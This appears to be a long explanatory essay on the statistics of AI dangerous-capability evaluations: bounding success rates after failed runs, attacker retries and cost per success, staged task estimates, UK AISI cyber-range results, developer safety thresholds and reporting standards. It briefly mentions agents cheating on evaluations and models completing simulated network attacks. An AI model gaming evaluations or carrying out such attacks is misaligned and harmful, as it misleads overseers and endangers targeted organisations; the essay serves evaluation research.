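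Averages can also hide real jumps. Barez and colleagues report that POLCA, a 2026 method that groups training examples whose losses change in similar ways, revealed concepts that a model learned abruptly at identifiable points, while the overall loss showed nothing unusual. If a benchmark's tasks depend on many such concepts and a model learns them at different times, the average score can rise smoothly even though the model learns each one abruptly.

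Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still an open question which ones reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Their conclusion counts against the "mirage" argument as a general explanation of the jumps that Wei and colleagues reported, but not as an explanation of jumps that disappear under a fair continuous metric.

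Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter standard for emergence than any test on a score curve. They consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient, and look for a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability and that changes the ability when researchers alter it. Benchmark evaluators would find this standard hard to apply because they often have no access to a model's internals. Finding such a mechanism also wouldn't show that a jump in scores is real, because a model could acquire the mechanism gradually. Berti and colleagues report that researchers have begun to find this kind of evidence for a handful of abilities, but that most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed have not been tested for it.

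## Judging a safety threshold when most runs fail

Developers often have to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold from a test that it failed in most or all runs. One verified success refutes the claim that the model can't do the task, whereas repeated failures don't prove that claim. One success shows little about reliability, however, since one success in 100 runs supports a 95% lower limit of only 0.05% on the success probability. Repeated failures also don't show that releasing the model is safe, because attackers may make far more attempts than the evaluator did.

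### Fifty test runs and 500 tries

Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. An evaluator who runs it 50 times has a 78% chance of seeing only failures (0.995^50). An attacker who runs it 500 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^500). The most likely outcome is therefore that the evaluator sees no successes and the attacker later succeeds.

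To rule this out by testing alone, the evaluator needs many more attempts than the attacker. If the attacker has B independent tries, and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the chance of any success is at most ε, the number of failures in a row must be at least

n = B × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

| Largest acceptable chance of success in 500 tries | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,161 |
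| 5% | about 29,200 |
| 1% | about 149,000 |

Running a long agent task 149,000 times is impractical, so evaluators have to combine the failed runs with other evidence or with assumptions about how the task works.

Because a single success counts for so much, someone has to check that it is real. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests on 38% of a set of real programming tasks. When METR reviewed a subset of the agent's submissions by hand, none was good enough to merge into the project without further work.

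A model may fail because of the test's limits rather than its own. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity tasks, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A test that gives every model the same small budget may therefore underestimate each new generation more than the last.

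The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, saw this with GPT-5.5. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the model solved five of the six longest tasks in one test suite on every attempt when capped at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, it solved all six every time.

METR (2024) recommends that evaluators make a basic effort to get the best performance out of a model, then judge whether more work would easily fix the remaining failures. A failure caused by a missing tool is little reassurance if an attacker could install the tool in an afternoon.

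### Whether the tries are independent

The figure of 92% assumes that each try has a fresh 0.5% chance of success. But the same average could arise because the model can break into only a few targets. This table compares three possibilities when the evaluator and the attacker each work on a single target picked at random:

| Source of the 0.5% average | All 50 test runs fail | At least one of 500 tries succeeds |
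|---|---|---|
| Every try at every target has a 0.5% chance | 78% | 92% |
| One target in 10 has a flaw that each try exploits 5% of the time | 91% | 10% |
| One target in 200 has a flaw that every try exploits | 99.5% | 0.5% |

An attacker who instead tries once at each of 500 different organisations has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in all three cases. Retrying at one organisation may therefore barely help an attacker, even when a campaign against many organisations would probably succeed.

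An evaluator can test for this by spreading the runs over several targets. With 50 runs at each of ten targets and an average success rate of 0.5%, the evaluator would get 2.5 passes on average. If three runs passed, all on the same target, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because three independent passes would fall on the same target only 1% of the time. But fewer than half of such tests would produce three or more passes, and with no passes there is nothing to compare.

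An earlier attempt can also help a later one. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, results improved on every benchmark where they studied this. Dividing the tokens among separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a computer system. For those tasks, 500 short, separate attempts may be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with fewer, longer ones.

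### What a success costs

How often an attacker can try depends partly on money. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting the *expected cost per success*, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. Irregular, which tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, gives two examples from a leading model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
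|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misuse of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat challenges with such manageable costs as practically solved. That is sensible if the attacker can keep trying, but the expected cost is only an average. On the cryptographic challenge, 59 runs cost about $224 in total and give an attacker a 64% chance of at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes 175 runs, which cost about $670.

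The estimate can be very uncertain. A success rate of 4.16% is roughly one success in 24 runs. If that was the sample, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.1% to 21%, so the expected cost could range from about $190 to $38,000. Evaluators should report the number of successes alongside the cost.

When no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before stopping, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. If runs are independent and cost about the same, the rule of three gives a lower limit on the expected cost per success. With 95% confidence, that cost is at least a third of the money spent, or about $3,300 after $10,000 of failures and 67 cents after $2.

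Irregular also says that zero successes still marks a likely capability threshold. That claim is too strong after only 50 runs. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of runs, at $3.81 per run, would usually fail all 50, yet its expected cost per success would be only $762.

These dollar figures matter most when a failed attempt costs the attacker nothing beyond the tokens. This is nearly true of many cyberattacks, because the attacker can choose among many targets and a failure often leaves the target unchanged. If each failure also uses up scarce equipment or weeks of work, the evaluator has to add those costs to the price of the tokens.

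Cost is a poor guide when a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign. With unlimited money, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + d − pd)

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of succeeding before a failed attempt is detected is 33% when each failure has a 1% chance of detection, 4.8% when it has a 10% chance, and 1.0% when it has a 50% chance. A state agency attacking one well-guarded system may therefore care more about succeeding in the first few attempts than about the cost of each one.

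Detection by the target is also different from detection by the company that runs the model. AISI points out that people can run copies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on private systems beyond the developer's monitoring. In that case, the developer can't see how often an attacker has failed and can't cut off access after suspicious attempts. A judgement that an attack is too expensive can also soon go out of date. Irregular notes that a success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year.

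### Testing a long task in stages

Instead of running a hard task thousands of times, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) divided it into ordered stages, or *milestones*. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, they started an agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the stage probabilities:

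P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage k | stages 1 to k − 1)

*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* illustrates the advantage of testing stages separately with a task whose two stages each have a 1 in 20 chance of success, which gives the whole task a 1 in 400 chance. The paper compares 100 complete runs with 100 runs of each stage, which require about the same total resources. About 95 of the complete runs would end at the first stage and give no information about the second. Testing the stages separately makes the variance of the estimate 9.5 times smaller.

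The method can also produce very low upper limits. On a four-stage task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every stage. Phuong and colleagues used a uniform prior on each stage's success probability and reported a one-sided 97.5% Bayesian upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial would succeed.

If forty runs of the whole task had all failed, the exact upper limit at the same confidence level would have been 8.8%. The limit from the four stages is far lower mainly because it assumes that the agent must pass all four in order and that its chances of success from the prepared states match those in a real run.

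*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, so that its estimates could be compared with the results of 100 complete runs per task. When a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every stage in order, the observed success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success.

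The agents found routes that the stages didn't allow for. In one case, a model solved a problem in marathons per hour when the expected intermediate answer was in kilometres per hour. In another, a model that failed an early stage still had a 1 in 12 chance of passing a later stage by guessing. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a clear sequence, so the underestimate could well be worse on open-ended tasks.

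Prepared states can make an estimate too low or too high. On one task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first stage, and all seven left poor work for the next stage to build on. Starting the second stage from those attempts made the estimate too low. Starting it from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%, when the true rate was about 1%.

If an agent makes no progress on a stage, Phuong and colleagues have a human expert choose each action from a list of the model's options. Choosing the option in position i multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even if the expert always picks the model's first choice, each step halves the estimate, so 20 trivial steps reduce it to less than one in a million. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little relation to actual success rates and were always too low.

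An estimate that is too low is dangerous when the goal is to show that a model is safe. The stage method is still useful for tasks with essentially one route, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. For tasks with many possible routes, evaluators shouldn't treat the product as an upper limit.

### When failed attempts keep their progress

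Even with a single route, an attacker's chances depend on how much progress they keep after a failure. An intruder who has stolen a working password can usually try the next step again, but one who loses access after a mistake has to start over.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how much this matters. Let every stage have the same small success probability p, and let B be the number of attempts at single stages. The chance of completing all k stages is then approximately:

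- B × p^k if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning;
- (B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps every stage it has passed.

The full analysis of the forty failures on "Implement paper" uses a 97.5% confidence level and a 1% limit on the chance that the agent ever completes the task. The forty failures support that limit for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if progress is kept.

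Ten failures at each of four stages are compatible with a success probability as high as 8.8% per stage. At that rate, an agent that has to start over after each failure has about a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in those attempts, so its chance is more than 99.9%.

A computer-assisted proof raises the limit from 169 attempts to 185 for an agent that starts over on each attempt. But this refinement matters much less than knowing whether the agent keeps its progress, which we can't tell from the forty failures.

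The calculation can also be wrong when the stages share a cause. Suppose both stages of a two-stage attack always succeed on one day in ten, when a certain service is exposed, and always fail on other days. Tests on randomly chosen days would give each stage a 10% success rate, and multiplying these rates gives 1%. The actual chance of completing both stages on the same day is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no stage's success probability rises above its value in the tests, whatever has happened before. They stress that the tests don't check this assumption.

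### The UK's simulated networks

These problems arise in AISI's tests of complete cyberattacks. One test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring it to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

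| Model | Runs finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Chance could easily explain the difference between three and six successes. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37, and reliably detecting a true difference between 30% and 60% would take 40 to 50 runs of each version. The newer checkpoint is probably better, though, because it also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier one had never finished it.

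The difference between 30% and 60% may hardly matter for a threshold decision. If an attacker can retry at will and the attempts are independent, ten tries at 30% produce at least one success 97% of the time. Even at the lower limit of 7%, 44 tries give a 95% chance of success. The difference matters far more if the attacker gets only one try.

The zero for Opus 4.6 was weak evidence that the model couldn't finish. It completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. If every step were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a 22% chance of finishing. Ten runs would then all fall short 9% of the time. This estimate is rough because real steps differ in difficulty, but an evaluator who knew the average would have had less reason to be surprised by the first completed run.

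The three successes showed that a model could carry out this attack from start to finish. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the successes didn't show that a model could successfully attack a well-defended company. AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks where the attacker already has access.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

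GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), its median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The number of attempts and their price would deter few attackers from using such a model on a network like this one.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI says readers should treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models' abilities, since larger budgets, better software or human help could improve the results. But they don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. Some Windows protections were off, and a router error let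 the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### How developers turn results into decisions

Developers usually base safety thresholds on what a model can do, not on the harm it is likely to cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. But a result such as 3 successes in 10 runs can't show whether a model is safe enough until someone decides how many tries an attacker would have, what those tries would cost, and how much progress the attacker would keep after a failure.

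A risk model would set out those assumptions and the steps that lead from the AI model's help to actual harm. Some policies lack one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds no description of a risk model in one provider's framework and gives that provider a score of 11% for risk modelling.

Companies have therefore relied on judgement, and sometimes on precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI likewise treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully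 help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels" so that it can respond before a model reaches a dangerous level. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level.

If a developer must apply safeguards unless it can rule out a dangerous capability, 50 failed runs may be far too few to avoid them. The same 50 failures would be enough if safeguards applied only after a demonstrated success. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That is a stronger claim than a precautionary "cannot rule out" decision, which a developer can make without showing that the model has reached the threshold.

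### False alarms and missed thresholds

Precaution has costs too. Unnecessary safeguards can delay a useful model and block legitimate work, such as a security team's search for flaws in its own software. If a false alarm costs F and a missed threshold costs M, stronger safeguards are worthwhile when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above

F / (F + M)

If missing the threshold is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off is 5%.

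Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and that a model below the threshold never succeeds. If crossing it means a success probability of 5% per attempt, 50 failures lower the evaluator's probability from 20% to 1.9%, and the developer can do without the stronger safeguards. If crossing it means a success probability of 0.5%, the same failures lower the evaluator's probability only to 16%, and it would take about 311 failures to get it below 5%. The developer therefore has to decide before the test what success probability would be dangerous. Otherwise, the same results could be used to justify either adding the safeguards or leaving them out.

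Events after a model's release are a poor test of whether an alarm about it was false. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when it launched. The lack of a catastrophe counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it doesn't show that precautions were unnecessary, because safeguards and better defences may have prevented harm.

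The two mistakes also differ in how easily a developer can correct them. A company can relax safeguards on a model it controls if further tests are reassuring, but it can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The case for precaution is therefore much stronger before an open-weight release.

Tests also tend to detect a threshold crossing late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat danger as a single scale and estimate a model's level as the highest it has demonstrated. In their analysis, a model always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. This leaves out false alarms but is useful for studying delays.

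If danger rises steadily and the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they have detected a crossing t months after it happens is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is their sensitivity per month of progress. For r = 0.5, the chance is zero at the moment of crossing, 63% after two months and 95% after six.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, task length grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so a developer whose tests might take six months to detect a crossing should set its alert threshold on tasks less than half as long as the ones it considers dangerous.

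## Reporting pass rates and threshold claims

Most people who rely on an evaluation see only a sentence or a table about it. If all they see is "0%", they can't calculate an upper limit on the pass rate, compare models fairly or judge what the result means for a safety decision. They could do all three if the report included a few more figures.

### What to report with a pass rate

| What to report | Why |
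|---|---|
| Passes and attempts | 0% could mean 0 of 3 or 0 of 3,000. |
| Number of tasks, and attempts per task | A hundred attempts at each of five tasks reveal much less about other tasks than five attempts at each of 100. |
| The metric and the value of k, including any task with a different k | A model with a 2% chance per attempt gets 2% on pass@1 and 45% on pass@30. |
| Limits on tokens, time and money, and how many attempts reached them | An attempt that runs out of tokens gets the same 0 as a wrong answer. |
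| Model version, reasoning setting, tools, prompts and safeguards | Changing any of them can change the success probability. |
| How the evaluator scored refusals, cheating and technical faults | METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored cheating. |
| Number of tasks the model never solved | An average of 2% could come from two tasks or from all 100. |
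| Which tasks the evaluator excluded, why, and whether before seeing the results | Dropping unsolved tasks raises the average. |
| The interval, its method, and whether it covers only these tasks or similar ones too | After no passes, the usual method gives an interval of 0% to 0%. |
| A partial score, if there is one, and the score of an agent that does nothing | It can separate models that never finish a task. |

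An evaluator can give hard tasks more attempts, but every task in an average should have the same k. Suppose a model passes each of 30 easy tasks half the time and each of 10 hard ones 3% of the time. Its pass@1 over all 40 is 38%. If the evaluator uses pass@1 for the easy tasks and pass@30 for the hard ones, the combined score is 52%, and the hard tasks look easier than the easy ones (60% against 50%).

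Omitting the number of attempts matters most when the score is zero. The abstract of the Codex paper reports GPT-3's score on HumanEval as 0% without the number of attempts. The upper limit on GPT-3's average success probability would be 1.8% with one attempt at each of the 164 problems, and 0.018% with a hundred attempts at each.

### What to report with a threshold claim

A claimed breakpoint needs the same details for each model on the curve, and five more:

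| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The metric | Exact match can turn a steady gain into a jump. |
| The resolution at the low end | A model that fails 100 attempts in a row could still have a success rate of 3%. |
| The models on either side of the break, and the number of training runs for each | Another run of the same size might land on the other side. |
| The smooth curve that the analyst tested, and how well it fit | Scores near the floor bend upwards anyway, so beating a straight line proves little. |
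| The range within which the change lies | The data can't locate a change more precisely than the gap between two tested models. |

For a safety threshold, readers also need to know how the result led to the decision:

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The decision rule, fixed before the runs | Otherwise, the same failures could justify either decision. |
| The number of attempts that the rule assumes an attacker has, and whether failed attempts keep their progress | A low chance per attempt can become a high chance over a campaign. |
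| The result that would have changed the decision | If no possible result would have changed it, the test played no part in it. |

Suppose a developer decides in advance to add safeguards unless the 95% upper limit on the success probability is below 5% per attempt. With no passes, it would need at least 59 attempts to meet that condition. One pass in 59 attempts would raise the limit to 7.8%, so the safeguards would apply. The rule still leaves substantial risk if attackers can retry, because a 5% chance per attempt gives a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The developer should therefore state how many attempts it assumed when it chose 5%.

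### Three weak statements, rewritten

All the numbers in these examples are invented. "The model scores 0%" could become:

> Model X (March version, high reasoning effort, safeguards off) passed 0 of 500 attempts, five at each of 100 tasks. Pass@1 and pass@5 are both 0%. Each attempt had the benchmark's standard prompt, a command line, no internet access, and a limit of 2 million tokens and three hours. Twelve attempts reached the token limit. No attempt ended in a refusal, a technical fault or cheating. The evaluator excluded 8 of the original 108 tasks before the runs because their answer keys were wrong. The average success probability is at most 0.60% on these 100 tasks and at most 3.0% on similar ones (exact one-sided 95% limits). The model met 31% of the checkpoints on average, compared with 12% for an agent that does nothing.

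A reader can now see that the model makes some progress and that the token limit affected few attempts. They can also see that the result is weak evidence about any single task, because five failures at one task are compatible with a success probability of up to 45%.

"The ability emerges at 70 billion parameters" could become:

> Each model made one attempt at each of 400 problems of 20 steps, scored by exact match. The models with 1, 4, 17 and 70 billion parameters passed 0, 0, 2 and 46 problems, respectively. Each zero is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.75%. The largest rise was between 17 and 70 billion parameters, and the evaluator tested no model between those sizes. A smooth logistic curve predicts 0.0, 0.1, 1.9 and 46.1 passes, so the results give no reason to prefer a breakpoint over a smooth rise. The average number of wrong steps per answer fell with model size, from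 8.9 to 7.0, 4.7 and 2.1. Each size had one training run.

The word "emerges" was removed because nothing in these results supports it. Even if a breakpoint had fitted much better than the smooth curve, the evaluator could have claimed only that an abrupt change occurred somewhere between 17 and 70 billion parameters.

The rewritten statement also covers only the four models tested. By contrast, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions in terms of "AI" as a category. If a small model fails every task, a reader of such an abstract may conclude that no AI system can do those tasks.

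"Performance rose ninefold" could become:

> Each model made ten attempts at each of the same 100 tasks, with the same prompts, tools and token limit. The pass rate rose from 1.0% for the old model (10 of 1,000 attempts) to 9.0% for the new one (90 of 1,000). The gain is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) of roughly 7 to 9 points on these tasks and 4 to 12 points on similar ones. The old model solved five tasks, each in two of its ten attempts. The new model solved those five and ten others, each in six of its ten attempts. Neither model solved the remaining 85.

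So the new model solved three times as many tasks and solved them three times as reliably. A rise from one pass in 100 attempts to nine in 100 would also be ninefold, but the 95% interval for that ratio would run from about 1.2 to nearly 400.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes simple checks on claims that one model is better than another, including whether the leader wins on more than 60% of a benchmark's parts and whether its lead survives the removal of a fifth of them. In more than half of the comparisons between top models on ten public leaderboards, the leader failed at least one of Oh's checks. These checks work for benchmarks with many subjects or datasets, but they don't suit task-by-task comparisons when scores are near zero. A model that solves 9 of 100 tasks can't win on more than nine of them, so it would fail both checks even against a model that solves none. In such cases,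 it is more informative to count the tasks that each model solves and the other doesn't.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance supports most of the items for pass rates but offers less on threshold claims. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include the UK and the US. It recommends making several attempts per task and documenting how the results are combined, for example by pass@k or a plain average. It also covers reasoning effort, safeguards and uncertainty.

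However, the network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. Many tests for safety thresholds use agents, so the guidance offers the least help where a misleading zero could do the most harm. Its most useful advice for threshold decisions is to use *preregistration*, in which evaluators approve the experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before they start work on the model. To draft that report, they have to decide what each possible result would mean.

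Some of the network's advice needs adapting for hard benchmarks. The network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings, and only the other 20–30% for the final score, a practice AISI describes in more detail in its protocol. This prevents evaluators from tuning a model to the tasks they report. But on a benchmark of 100 tasks, it leaves only 20 to 30 for the final test. If the model fails them all with one attempt each, the upper limit on its pass rate for similar tasks is between 9.5% and 14%, compared with 3.0% if it fails all 100. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator who expects a score near zero has good reason to keep more tasks for the final test.

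Guidance on confidence intervals also tends to assume that the model passes at least one task. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a score of 83 out of 100, with an interval of 74% to 89%. That matches the Wilson method, while the usual method gives 76% to 90%, so the choice of method hardly matters. It matters a lot after 0 passes in 100, because the usual method then gives an interval with no width. Arawjo points out that official calls for intervals often leave the choice of method to evaluators.

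*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates *benchmark accuracy*, which describes performance on the tasks in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which describes performance on similar tasks. Two AI models can differ significantly in the first without differing significantly in the second, so evaluators should say which one they mean. The report also demonstrates statistical models that estimate AI models' ability and task difficulty together. These can give narrower intervals, but they still need a prior when an AI model fails every task.

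NIST's broader guidance, AI 800-2, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a first draft until March 2026. One example protocol in the guidance limits an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens, according to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026). Using the same limit for every model makes the comparison fairer, but it can also keep them all at zero on a long task, so reports should state the limit next to the score.

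Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft treats repeated attempts too much as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers, who use five attempts per task themselves, want several to be a basic requirement because an agent that always fails the same tasks needs a different remedy from one that fails different tasks each time. For the same reason, a report should include the number of tasks never solved.

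### What researchers and developers publish

Published research falls well short of this guidance. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 18.4% of the full-text papers they audited gave the evaluation date. Of those on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fill such gaps.

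AI developers sometimes report both k and the number of trials behind a pass@k score. Anthropic's published score for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified is 80.8%, which Gringras and Salahshoor describe as pass@1 averaged over 25 trials. With 500 tasks, that makes 12,500 attempts, so the standard error is at most 0.35 percentage points for these tasks and at most 1.8 when the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks. Readers can calculate these limits only because Anthropic gave both k and the number of trials. Reporting both would be even more useful for a score of 0%.

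Decisions about safety thresholds are harder to check. Anthropic disclosed that it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI disclosed the same about ChatGPT agent. An outsider checking these decisions also needs to know what test results would have led each company not to apply the safeguards.

AISI's account of Claude Mythos Preview is closer to what readers need because it gives the number of runs, the average number of steps completed, and the defences missing from the simulated network.

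Developers may be disclosing less overall. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases. The index covers much more than evaluations, so the fall is only indirect evidence about how companies report test results.

### Cost, hazardous detail and the demand for one number

Full reporting adds little expense because the evaluator already has most of the information. One attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 at all 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 costs about $7,800, and stating "108 tasks, one attempt each" in the report adds nothing to that cost. Oh similarly argues that researchers can match their claims to their evidence without new experiments. Arawjo's free software can calculate intervals from a spreadsheet of results.

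An evaluator who can't afford extra attempts, models of intermediate size or expert checks of answer keys can still report what the smaller test supports, such as "0 of 30, upper limit 9.5%". Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs costs far less than running more evaluations, so it is a good use of a small budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. A sensible minimum is to report the counts, k, the limits and the excluded tasks, because readers can't reconstruct them later.

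The worry about hazardous detail is justified for some items. If a public report showed that a model could complete every stage of a weapons task except one, a malicious user would learn which stage required outside help. Prompts that get round a model's safeguards are also dangerous to publish. But a count such as 0 of 50 or the value of k gives an attacker no instructions.

ISED recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. Under that approach, the public version could give the overall pass rate, the interval and a general description of the tasks, and a government institute could receive the stage results and the prompts. ISED also recommends keeping some test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Neither recommendation justifies leaving out the number of attempts.

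Decision makers often need a single number, but it should be relevant to their question. After fifty failures in a row, a success rate of "at most 5.8% per attempt" is almost as short to report as 0%, and readers are much less likely to mistake it for proof of safety.

Researchers at Princeton University note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone. If it has a 90% chance of handling each request correctly, independently of the others, it gets ten in a row right only 35% of the time. A manager who plans to let it work unsupervised should see the 35% alongside the 90% and the number of attempts.
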